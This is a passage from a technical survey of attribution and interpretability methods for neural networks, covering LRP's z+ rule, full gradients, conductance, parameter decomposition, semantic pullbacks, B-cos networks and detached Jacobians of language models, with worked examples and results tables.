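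Arras and colleagues score the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, taking as many pixels as the mask contains. If the mask covers 200 pixels and 150 of the top 200 lie inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.75.

They trained a network that answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and tried several versions of each explanation method. The best form of LRP used the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the input, as in deep Taylor decomposition. Using the ε rule for the last three layers gave similar or slightly worse results. Using the ε rule everywhere, with ε = 0.001, did very poorly. With such a small ε, the rule should be close to gradient × input.

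It seems strange that the z⁺ rule was so good at finding the right object if its maps ignore the later layers. Sixt and Landgraf report that Arras and colleagues suggested convergence might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers. But the z⁺ rule had already converged almost completely in a network of six layers.

To look for another explanation, Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 of its z⁺ maps. The map highlighted different objects when they changed the question, but it did not visibly change when they kept the question and computed it for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "sphere" instead of "cube".

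The difference comes from the design of the network, which combines the question with the image features partway through. A new question changes the values of the hidden units after that point, and the z⁺ rule uses these values to divide relevance, so the map can follow the question. The answer depends on the last layers, which have almost no influence on the pattern of the map. The benchmark changes the question but always explains the network's own answer, so it cannot detect this problem.

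Arras and colleagues think class sensitivity is a somewhat overstated goal for ordinary image classifiers. The hidden layers detect the same features whichever class one explains, and only the last layer combines them into separate scores. Similar maps are also partly reasonable in Sixt and Landgraf's experiment, because the evidence for "sphere" and for "cube" lies on the same object. But the same feature can count for one answer and against the other, and the z⁺ rule cannot show this because it gives both answers a positive map. Sixt and Landgraf add that retraining the final layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would not change the map.

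## Full gradients and weight attributions: crediting biases, hidden units and weights

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives every hidden unit a share of the score as it works backward to the pixels. The ordinary backward pass also computes a signal at every layer, from which we can compute the derivative of the score with respect to any hidden unit, bias or weight. Multiplying this derivative by the value of that unit, bias or weight gives its credit, an estimate of how much it adds to the score.

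### The signal at each layer

Suppose a layer receives the values a and computes the sums zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ. Let δᵢ be the derivative of the score S with respect to zᵢ, which is the backward signal just after the gate. The chain rule gives

∂S/∂bᵢ = δᵢ and ∂S/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢaⱼ

The derivative with respect to a unit's value after ReLU is the backward signal just before it passes through the ReLU gate. A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions, so the weight's derivative is the sum over those positions of the weight's input times the backward signal at its output.

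For the small network's first score at x = (2, 1), the hidden units have δ = (4, −1, 0).

| Weights | Values | Derivatives | Weight × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden unit | (1, −1) | (8, 4) | (8, −4) |
| Pixels to second hidden unit | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Pixels to third hidden unit | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Hidden units to first score | (4, −1, 2) | (1, 3, 0) | (4, −3, 0) |

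The six products in the first layer add up to the score, 1, and so do the three products in the output layer.

This holds for every layer of a ReLU network without biases. Adding up a layer's products gives

Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼδᵢaⱼ = Σᵢ δᵢzᵢ

If unit i has gate mᵢ and receives the signal gᵢ from above, then δᵢ = mᵢgᵢ and the unit's value is hᵢ = mᵢzᵢ. So δᵢzᵢ = gᵢhᵢ, which is also the sum of the products for the weights leaving the unit. The total is therefore the same in every layer. At the output, δ is 1 and z is the score, so the total equals the score.

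In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) prove this for each unit separately. In the table, the products entering the three hidden units add up to 4, −3 and 0, and so do the products leaving them.

Credits from different layers overlap, so adding them together counts the same contributions more than once. All the products in the table add up to 2, twice the score, and in a bias-free network with K layers the total would be K times the score. Every path from a pixel to the score passes through one weight in each layer, so each layer's total includes that path's contribution. For example, the path from the first pixel through the first hidden unit contributes 2 · 1 · 4 = 8, which is the first product in the table and also part of the output layer's product of 4.

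With biases, the score equals the sum of the products for one layer's weights plus the bias credits of that layer and all later ones. In the earlier example with a bias of 1 on the first hidden unit, the score is 5. The first layer's weights account for 1 of this and the bias for 4. The output layer's products (8, −3, 0) sum to 5, so they already include the first layer's bias credit.

Because each layer has the same total credit in a bias-free network, the average credit per weight is smaller in larger layers. VGG16's first convolution has 1,728 weights and its largest ones have about 2.36 million, so without biases the average credit would be about 1,365 times smaller in the largest layers. Tanaka and colleagues used this to explain why pruning, the removal of unneeded weights, can fail. Methods that scored weights in a similar way and removed the lowest-scoring ones in a single pass could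 delete an entire large layer, leaving a network that could not be trained. Lower credit is therefore not a good reason to think a weight matters less than one in another layer.

Batch normalisation breaks the identity during training, when it computes its mean and standard deviation from the current batch. Multiplying all the weights that enter a unit by the same positive number then doesn't change the output, so the products of those weights and their gradients add up to zero. The identity holds again when the statistics are fixed, if we include the biases that normalisation adds.

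### Full gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, split a score into the same pixel and bias terms that Wan and colleagues later used in AdjointBackMapV2:

S(x) = Σₚ xₚ ∂S/∂xₚ + Σᵢ bᵢ ∂S/∂bᵢ

Srinivas and Fleuret call the gradient together with the bias credits the full gradient.

They argue that no map with one number per pixel can both stay constant within a linear region, as the gradient does, and determine the score once the input is known. An ideal map would do both. In a linear region the score is wᵀx + b, which has D + 1 parameters for D pixels, so a map of D numbers must be the same for some pairs of functions with different scores. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, it could store two numbers in one by interleaving their digits. The gradient, for example, is constant within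 the region but omits b.

Integrated gradients does the opposite. One of Srinivas and Fleuret's example functions equals x₁ + 3x₂ along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ up to (1, 1), and 3x₁ + x₂ beyond it. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The credits add up to the score at both points, but x₂ gets more credit at the first and x₁ at the second, even though the gradient is (3, 1) at both.

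The full gradient has both properties because it has more entries, but it can assign the score to constants that carry little information about the image. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to the input, so it misses the effect of removing the input, as the gradient does.

The split also applies to smooth activation functions if the output minus the derivative times the input is counted as an implicit bias. In the earlier example of tanh at an input of 2, the implicit bias is 0.96 − 0.14 = 0.82. Unlike an ordinary bias, it changes with the input. Srinivas and Fleuret also count the constants from batch normalisation as implicit biases, and found that implicit biases were often much larger than explicit ones.

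### Turning bias credits into a map

A convolutional layer adds the same bias to a channel at every position, but δ differs between positions. If the bias is 0.5 and δ is (2, 0, −1) at three positions, the credits are (1, 0, −0.5). These credits form a map with the same layout as the channel, and the map can be enlarged to the size of the image.

FullGrad, the picture that Srinivas and Fleuret make from these credits, adds up the maps of all channels c in all convolutional layers:

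M = ψ(∇S ⊙ x) + Σ_c ψ(b_c δ_c)

Here ψ takes absolute values, rescales each map to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges it. Without ψ, all the entries would sum to the score, apart from the bias credits of any fully connected layers, which have no positions and so do not appear in the picture. Applying ψ destroys this exact sum and makes a channel whose largest credit is 0.001 count as much as one whose largest credit is 10. The picture therefore shows where many channels have relatively large credits, not how much of the score comes from each place.

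Srinivas and Fleuret first tested FullGrad by blacking out pixels in ImageNet validation images and measuring the change in VGG-16's highest score. When they removed the most salient pixels, several methods did about as well as choosing pixels at random, because scattered black pixels create edges that confuse the network. They removed the least salient pixels instead, so a smaller change means a better map. Removing the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the score less than doing the same with gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions using a hidden layer's channels. Smooth maps may have an advantage in this test, since their least salient pixels form whole regions with few edges, but Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth.

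They then blacked out the most salient pixels in every CIFAR-100 image and trained a new nine-layer network on the altered images. Retraining lets the network adapt to the black pixels, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried useful information. Removing the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy the most, averaged over three runs. This is indirect evidence about the original network, because the new network can learn from features that the original one ignored, and even from the positions of the missing pixels.

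Results on handwritten digits depend heavily on ψ. The table reports two tests. The first removes the least salient pixels and measures the relative change in the output, where lower is better. The second erases pixels to turn an 8 into a 3 and measures the change in the log-odds between the two classes, where higher is better.

| Method | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed | Turning 8 into 3 |
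|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| Gradient | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 11.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 10.81 |
| FullGrad with absolute values | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 8.26 |
| FullGrad with signs | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 12.93 |

For these two tests, Srinivas and Fleuret left out the rescaling. Taking absolute values helped with removing pixels but hurt when turning an 8 into a 3, which requires knowing whether a pixel counts for or against the 8. The differences in the last column are small compared with the standard deviations, which are about 18 to 21 for every method except the random one. Integrated gradients probably does so well at removing pixels because it gives black pixels zero credit, and blacking out a black pixel changes nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend choosing ψ to suit the evaluation that matters for the application. This is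 practical advice, but a good result then partly reflects the choice of ψ.

### Credit for hidden units

A hidden unit's value times its derivative, which is its relevance under the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, cannot show what happens when a gate switches. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, address this with conductance, which applies integrated gradients to hidden units. For a unit y, an input x and a baseline x′,

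Cond(y) = Σₚ (xₚ − x′ₚ) ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂y)(∂y/∂xₚ) dα

with the derivatives taken at x′ + α(x − x′). The formula looks expensive because it needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel, and Dhamdhere and colleagues could test only 100 images in one experiment for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over pixels is just the rate at which y changes along the path:

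Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

One can take small steps from the baseline to the input, multiply the output's derivative with respect to the unit by the unit's change at each step, and add the results. Each step needs only one backward pass.

In an earlier example, lowering the first pixel from 2 to 0 left the small network's first score at 1. Conductance shows that the hidden units' effects on the score cancel out. With (0, 1) as the baseline, the hidden values go from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 3, 0). The output weights are (4, −1, 2), so the conductances are 4, −2 and −2, which add up to zero. The value times the derivative at (2, 1) gives the third unit no credit because its value there is 0, although it contributed 2 to the score at the baseline.

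The conductances of any one layer add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. As with weight credits, one shouldn't add conductances from different layers.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a GoogLeNet classifier by removing one filter (all the units of one channel) at a time. For each of 100 images, they compared the credit of each of the ten highest-ranked filters with the drop in the score when that filter was removed. They did the same for a review-sentiment classifier, but with all its filters.

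| Measure | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Value × derivative | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Derivative averaged along the path | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Value alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

They consider the test biased towards value × derivative, because removing one filter is close to taking a derivative. That is true, but for predicting the effect of removing one filter, that simpler measure is the better one here. The low correlations for value alone are more instructive. A strongly active unit can raise the score, lower it or have no effect, so its activity is a poor guide to its role.

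Conductance did better than value × derivative at choosing filters that characterise a class. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected filters by their average credit and trained a simple classifier on them to distinguish five classes. With five filters, the average accuracy over four such tasks was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for value × derivative. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 87.8% and 84.4%.

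Shrikumar and colleagues removed 10% of the units in a layer of a digit classifier at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of those units' credits. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps and 255.3 for the derivative times the change from the baseline. Conductance, which follows the path from the baseline, took about 40 times as long without reducing the error there. DeepLIFT had a lower error, 145.7. Shrikumar and colleagues caution that multiplying the derivative by the change can fail badly when units saturate.

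### Groups of hidden units

A list of credits for thousands of units is hard to read. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. Their method, CODEC, uses ten-step integrated gradients to compute hidden-unit credits for the highest class score and adds them up within each channel. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the channel credits from many images. The autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each image's credits from a few patterns, called modes, each of which is a weighted group of channels.

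They applied CODEC to ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer they examined, credits were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was. In early layers, a channel with large positive credits at some positions usually had large negative ones at others. This link weakened with depth, so later channels mostly either supported or opposed the chosen class. The modes accounted for about 85% of the variance in the credits, and in middle layers they matched individual classes better than modes learned from activity did.

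To test whether the modes affect the output, Melander and colleagues removed a mode's most important channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could recognise little except that class. Across the 1,000 classes, credit modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activity modes. Since both kinds of mode come from the same autoencoder, this is good evidence that the credits contain information about the output that activity lacks. The comparison does not show that the autoencoder is better than averaging the credits over images of a class.

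Activity and credit modes differed most clearly in ViT-B, a vision transformer. In the features passed between its blocks, activity modes matched the classes more closely than credit modes did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in a credit mode lowered performance on the intended class more than on other classes, while removing those in an activity mode did the opposite. So a unit can be a good indicator of a class without helping the network choose it. These effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, and removing a whole attention or fully connected layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because the residual connection bypasses it.

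CODEC can also map a mode back to the pixels by letting the backward signal pass only through the mode's channels and multiplying the result by the image. For the first hidden unit of the small network, this gives 4·(1, −1) ⊙ (2, 1) = (8, −4), the same as the unit's weight credits. In ResNet-50, two modes linked to "violin" highlighted shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. Melander and colleagues choose the modes with integrated gradients but draw the maps with the plain gradient to save time. The two methods agree exactly only if the gradients stay constant along the integration path, so a map need not add up to the credit used to select its mode.

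They also studied a three-layer network that predicts how retinal cells respond to natural scenes. When several modes drove a cell at once, the gradient of its response with respect to the image changed with the combination of modes. This suggests which groups of real cells might produce the changing responses, but only an experiment on a retina could confirm it.

### Groups of weights

A single weight is rarely a meaningful unit, since a network can spread one function over many weights in several layers and use the same weight for many functions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore introduce attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component has a value for every weight in the network. APD looks for components that are as simple as possible,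 with only a few needed for any one input.

To decide which components an input uses, APD computes a credit for each. For component P_c and a network with d outputs f_o,

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o (Σ_w P_{c,w} ∂f_o/∂w)² ]

The inner sum adds up the weight × derivative products over all weights w, using only the component's part of each weight. It estimates how much output o would fall without the component. Squaring these estimates and averaging them over the outputs combines them into one number.

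Suppose three components each contain the weights entering one hidden unit of the small network. For the first unit, the inner sums are 4 for the first score and 1 for the second, so its credit is √((16 + 1)/2) ≈ 2.9. For the second unit, the inner sums are −3 and 6, so its credit is about 4.7. The third unit has a credit of 0. These credits are unsigned, so they rank the components but don't add up to a score.

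In each training step, APD keeps only the components with the highest credits, runs the network with them alone, and adjusts them to reproduce the original output. A penalty on the rank of each component's weight matrices keeps the components simple.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks with known solutions. One network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restores it. APD should find a separate component for each feature.

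| Features | Dimensions | Average cosine similarity to the true weights | Average length relative to the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The components had almost exactly the right directions but were about 7% to 11% too short. A singular value decomposition could not have found them, because it yields no more components than there are dimensions.

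Another network had 50 hidden units but computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random but kept those responsible for the current inputs, the output changed little. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this was more common when the hidden units were split between two layers. APD can therefore separate functions that share hidden units, but it needed extensive tuning, and its memory use could grow with the square of the number of weights.

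### Why later methods dropped gradient credits

APD uses the derivative to estimate the effect of removing a component, but the derivative only describes small changes to the weights. The small network's first weight has a credit of 8, yet setting it to zero switches off the first hidden unit and lowers the first score from 1 to −3, a drop of only 4. The first weight of the third hidden unit has a credit of 0, yet setting it to zero switches that unit on and raises the score by 2. Braun and colleagues suspected that such errors were one reason for APD's sensitivity to its settings. Training adjusts the components that the credits select, so errors in the credits can lead it to adjust the wrong ones.

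Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced APD's credits with learned importance values. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), this family of methods uses an auxiliary network to predict which rank-1 components matter for an input, and training requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the others is removed. The stochastic version tests this with random masks. Backpropagation still trains the components and the auxiliary network, but a component's importance now depends on what happens when components are actually removed. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this method is less sensitive to its settings, avoids the shrunken components and recovers the known solutions of small networks more accurately.

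Random removals can miss a harmful combination, so a later version, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), searches for the removals that do the most damage. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports that researchers have applied this version to a four-block language model with 28 million non-embedding parameters. It also introduces a variant that saves computation by decomposing only the parts of a network that process a chosen set of data.

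Researchers still use gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for a few directions in weight space that can rebuild the gradients of individual examples. But the largest decompositions of any kind are still small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts them at about 100 million parameters, between a tenth and a thousandth of the size of the Gemma 2 language models. Researchers have already published dictionaries of hidden-layer features for the Gemma 2 models.

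## Semantic Pullbacks: networks with smooth gates and attention

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient's inner product with the input equals the score. This reconstruction identity holds because each gate is 0 or 1 and stays fixed when the input changes slightly. Most language models and many image networks use activation functions whose gates vary smoothly, along with normalisation and attention. Their gradients still predict small changes in a score, but the inner product no longer equals the score. Freezing the gates restores the identity, but the resulting map predicts small changes less well.

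### Two maps for one score

The activation function SiLU multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is the unit's gate. At z = 1 the gate is 0.731, and so is the output. By the product rule, the derivative of the output is

σ(z) + z σ′(z)

At z = 1 the derivative is 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928. The second term appears because raising z also opens the gate further. Multiplying the derivative by z therefore gives 0.928, while multiplying the gate by z gives the correct output, 0.731. GELU behaves the same way. Its gate is Φ(z), the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and at z = 1 its output is 0.841 but its derivative is 1.083.

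For a whole network without biases, we can write f(x) = W(x) x, where the matrix W(x) combines the weights with the gates for the input x. A small change v in the input has two effects:

Jv = W(x) v + (the change in W that v causes) x

The frozen-gate adjoint, W(x)ᵀ, ignores the second effect. It satisfies the reconstruction identity because ⟨W(x)ᵀu, x⟩ = ⟨u, W(x)x⟩ = ⟨u, f(x)⟩. Satkiewicz and colleagues call W(x)ᵀu the pullback of u and argue that it is the natural generalisation of a linear model's weight vector. In JAX, "pullback" refers instead to the adjoint of the full Jacobian.

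Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the small network shows the difference. At x = (2, 1), the first score becomes −0.47. The last column of the table shows how much the score changes when the first pixel rises by 0.1.

| | Map | Dot product with x | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | | −0.47 | 0.26 |
| Gradient | (2.48, −4.65) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Frozen-gate adjoint | (1.43, −3.34) | −0.47 | 0.14 |

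With ReLU, one map both reproduced the score and predicted the change. Here, the gradient predicts the change well, but its dot product with the image has the wrong sign. The frozen-gate adjoint reproduces the score but predicts only about half of the change.

Freezing a gate can also reverse the direction of an effect. At z = −2, SiLU's gate is 0.119 and its output is −0.238. Raising z to −1.9 lowers the output to −0.247, because the gate grows by a larger proportion than z shrinks in magnitude. If the gate were frozen at 0.119, the same change would raise the output, because the gate is positive.

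### Normalisation and attention

RMSNorm, a normalisation common in language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4) this is 3.54, so the output is (0.85, 1.13). With the divisor frozen, the map of the first output is (0.283, 0). Its dot product with (3, 4) is 0.85, equal to the first output.

The true gradient of the first output is (0.181, −0.136), and its dot product with (3, 4) is zero. This happens for every input, because doubling the vector also doubles the divisor and leaves the output unchanged. Gradient × input attributions therefore sum to zero for a path that begins with normalisation, however much that path contributes to the score. In a transformer, residual connections bypass the normalisation, so the total for the whole network is usually not zero, but it need not match the score.

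Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries. This step is linear, so a program can leave it unfrozen and still get exact reconstruction. Satkiewicz and colleagues freeze the mean along with the divisor, so the mean acts as a bias and the map no longer accounts for the whole output.

Attention needs a different kind of gate. A transformer represents each token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image, by a vector. From these vectors, an attention layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V, and combines them as

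Y = AV, where A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

and d is the length of a key. Each row of A contains the attention weights of one token, which sum to 1, and the token's output is the average of the values with those weights. The frozen-gate adjoint holds A constant and sends the backward signal only through V.

Suppose a token with a fixed query of 1 attends to two tokens, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, each of which serves as its own key and value. The attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 1.76. The frozen map is (0.881, 0.119), whose dot product with the input (2, 0) equals the output, while the true gradient is (1.091, −0.091). A small increase in x₂ raises the output by increasing the second value, but lowers it by drawing attention away from the first token, and the second effect is larger. The frozen map shows which values the layer used but not why the layer attended to them, which in a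 language model may be most of what a person wants to know.

### Softened gates as a local average

In convolutional networks with ReLU and max-pooling, the adjoint with frozen gates is already the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues obtain a different map by softening the gates only in the backward pass, so the network's classifications don't change.

For ReLU, semantic pullbacks replace the gate of 0 or 1 with Φ(z/τ), where the temperature τ sets how gradually the gate opens. The justification is that Φ(z/τ) averages the gate over similar images. If a unit's sum varies among those images with a normal distribution around z and standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the share of them for which the unit is on. For max-pooling, semantic pullbacks divide the incoming signal among the positions in the window by a softmax of the values divided by τ. With τ = 0.3 and a window of (2.9, 3, 0), the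 first position receives 42% of the signal and the second receives 58%, whereas the true derivative sends everything to the second.

With τ = 0.6, the paper's setting for ReLU, the gates of the original small network at (2, 1) change from (1, 1, 0) to about (0.95, 1, 0.05). The map of the first score changes from (3, −5) to (2.71, −4.71). Its dot product with the image is 0.71, but the score is 1, so the softened map no longer reconstructs the score exactly. This weakens the argument for preferring pullbacks to gradients on principle, because in the two convolutional networks the paper tests, the softening that sets the method apart from the gradient also breaks this identity.

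At (2, 2), the first and third units are exactly at their thresholds, so their gates are 0.5. The softened map is (0, −2), which matches the SmoothGrad average computed earlier but takes one backward pass instead of many. The first pixel doesn't show up in either map.

The agreement is exact here because the network has only one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a path from a pixel to the score passes through several gates, and the method multiplies their averages. Suppose two units on a path are each on for half of the nearby images. If they are on for the same half, the path is open for half of the images. If they are on for opposite halves, it is never open. The method assigns the path a weight of 1/4 in both cases. Satkiewicz and colleagues state that their argument assumes the units vary independently. They consider this less plausible for attention and layer normalisation, so they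 leave those gates unsoftened.

### Ascent along the map

A single map may show only part of a pattern that the image contains weakly. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore also change the image in small steps along the softened map, which they recompute after each step:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α ν(x⁽ᵗ⁾)/‖ν(x⁽ᵗ⁾)‖

Here ν is the map and α is the step length. PullbackAscent usually takes five steps of length 20 and uses the total change in the image as the explanation. Each step along an unsoftened map would raise the score if the gates stayed fixed. Because the gates can change, an increase isn't guaranteed, as the SiLU unit at z = −2 shows.

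When the target class was "ostrich", ten steps with semantic pullbacks added recognisable necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich. The same procedure with gradients mostly produced noise.

If the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 1, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a Euclidean length of about 388, and five steps can move it by up to 100, about a quarter of that length. The pictures are good evidence that the network's weights encode what an ostrich looks like, but weaker evidence about the original classification, because the necks and beaks in the final map were not in the original photograph.

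### Results on three image classifiers

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their maps on ResNet-50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They report five main measures:

- Infidelity replaces patches of the image with random values and measures how badly the map predicts the change in the score.
- Focus uses mosaics of several photographs and measures how much of the map falls on those of the target class.
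- Faithfulness correlation compares the size of the map's values in greyed-out patches with the resulting fall in the score.
- Monotonicity correlation ranks groups of pixels by their values in the map and by how strongly the score responds to noise in them.
- Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map when the image changes slightly.

Lower values are better for the first and last measures, and higher values for the others.

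| Network | Method | Infidelity | Focus | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.639 |
| ResNet-50 | Soft pullback | 5.99 | 0.746 | 0.389 | 0.420 | 0.119 |
| ResNet-50 | PullbackAscent | 5.38 | 0.726 | 0.382 | 0.421 | 0.244 |
| VGG11 | Gradient | 100.1 | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.316 | 0.898 |
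| VGG11 | SmoothGrad | 52.0 | 0.562 | 0.513 | 0.385 | 0.781 |
| VGG11 | Soft pullback | 16.3 | 0.614 | 0.606 | 0.375 | 0.212 |
| VGG11 | PullbackAscent | 5.62 | 0.623 | 0.570 | 0.312 | 0.390 |
| PVT | Gradient | 8.91 | 0.557 | 0.105 | 0.185 | 1.034 |
| PVT | SmoothGrad | 8.80 | 0.594 | 0.096 | 0.280 | 0.569 |
| PVT | Pullback | 6.26 | 0.617 | 0.119 | 0.164 | 1.066 |
| PVT | PullbackAscent | 1.63 | 0.554 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.855 |

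Pullbacks can also replace gradients inside SmoothGrad and FusionGrad, which perturbs the weights as well as the image. Across the three networks, this improved 46 of 60 comparisons, worsened 7 and had an unclear effect on 7. Infidelity and Focus improved every time, but the two correlation metrics improved in only 11 of 24 comparisons. SmoothGrad with ordinary gradients had the best monotonicity correlation on VGG11 and PVT.

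PVT is the only network that isolates the effect of freezing gates, because none of its gates are softened. Compared with the gradient, the frozen-gate adjoint lowered infidelity by about 30% and improved Focus, but did slightly worse on monotonicity and sensitivity. The much larger gains on ResNet-50 and VGG11 come entirely from softening and depend on how much is used. Reducing the ReLU temperature from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the soft pullback's infidelity on ResNet-50 from 5.99 to 25.5.

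The infidelity results need some care, because the formula depends on the scale of the map:

E[(⟨e, I⟩ − (S(x) − S(x − I)))²]

Here e is the map, I is the random change to the image and S is the score. If a map predicted every change in the score perfectly, doubling it would make every prediction twice as large as it should be. The length of an ascent map depends on the chosen step size, so comparing raw maps would be meaningless. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore rescale each map to fit the changes in the score as well as possible. This correction seems to work, because one-step ascent gives the soft pullback with a different length, and their infidelities on ResNet-50 were almost the same, at 5.96 for one-step ascent and 5.99 for the soft pullback.

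Rescaling also puts a lower bound on how much the score changed. Scaling a map down to zero would leave an error equal to the average squared change in the score. If the scale is fitted separately for each image, a map's infidelity can't exceed this average. The gradient's infidelity of 83.3 then means that the average was at least 83.3, so the soft pullback accounted for over 92% of it. That is hard to reconcile with a faithfulness correlation of only 0.389. One possible explanation is that most of the random changes lower the score by a similar amount. A map can then have a low infidelity by predicting the typical fall, even if it is poor at predicting which patches matter most. The two measures alter the image differently, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct.

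Low sensitivity is also weak evidence that a softened map is good. As the temperature rises, every ReLU gate approaches 1/2, and the map of a plain ReLU network becomes the same for every image. That map would have a sensitivity of zero, which is the best possible score.

The results on class sensitivity are less clear. For each image, Satkiewicz and colleagues correlated the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. On ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.03 for the gradient and 0.06 for the soft pullback, but positive and negative correlations can cancel in an average. The standard deviation was 0.23 for the gradient and 0.42 for the soft pullback, so the soft pullback's maps for two classes were typically more strongly correlated, positively or negatively, than the gradient's. PullbackAscent's average correlation was 0.21. They suggest that it reuses features that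 several classes share.

The method doesn't track the contribution of biases. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that a bias mainly determines which gates open and has no direction of its own in the input. Leaving biases out is reasonable if the map is meant to show a preferred direction, but not if it is meant to account for the score. In one earlier example, a bias supplied four of the five points.

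### B-cos networks

Another approach is to design the network so that its frozen-gate adjoint is readable. B-cos networks replace each weighted sum with

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · wᵀx

where w is a weight vector of length 1, cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a constant greater than 1. The power of the cosine is a smooth gate. For x = (2, 1) and B = 2, the weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.894 and give an output of 0.894 · 2 = 1.79. Weights that point exactly along x give the largest possible output, 2.24. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights match its input, and training to produce high scores for the right classes pushes the weights towards patterns in the data.

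With the gates frozen, the whole network is again a single linear map for each image, and the map's rows tend to resemble the parts of the image that support each class. However, this requires a special architecture. A variant called B-cosification converts existing networks, but they then need further training.

Satkiewicz and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that ordinary networks already have weights aligned with their inputs. They don't measure this alignment directly, for example by computing the angle between the map and the image. Their clearest pictures also come from softened gates and repeated steps, whereas a B-cos network applies the displayed linear map in its forward pass. Even a perfectly aligned map can fail to explain anything, as with the dimmed copy of the image described earlier.

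### The detached Jacobian of a language model

A language model represents each token of a text by a vector called an embedding, and computes an output vector from which it predicts the next token. A backward map therefore has an entry for each number in each embedding. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied frozen gates to several families of open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. Many of these models have no biases, so the output y is exactly

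y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is what Golden calls the detached Jacobian for that token. The name comes from the programming command that tells a library to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates.

Golden compared this sum with the model's output for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The standard deviation of the error was about a millionth of the output's in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic, which is about the size of the rounding errors in each format. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output. As with the tests of AdjointBackMap, the match confirms only that the algebra and the program are correct.

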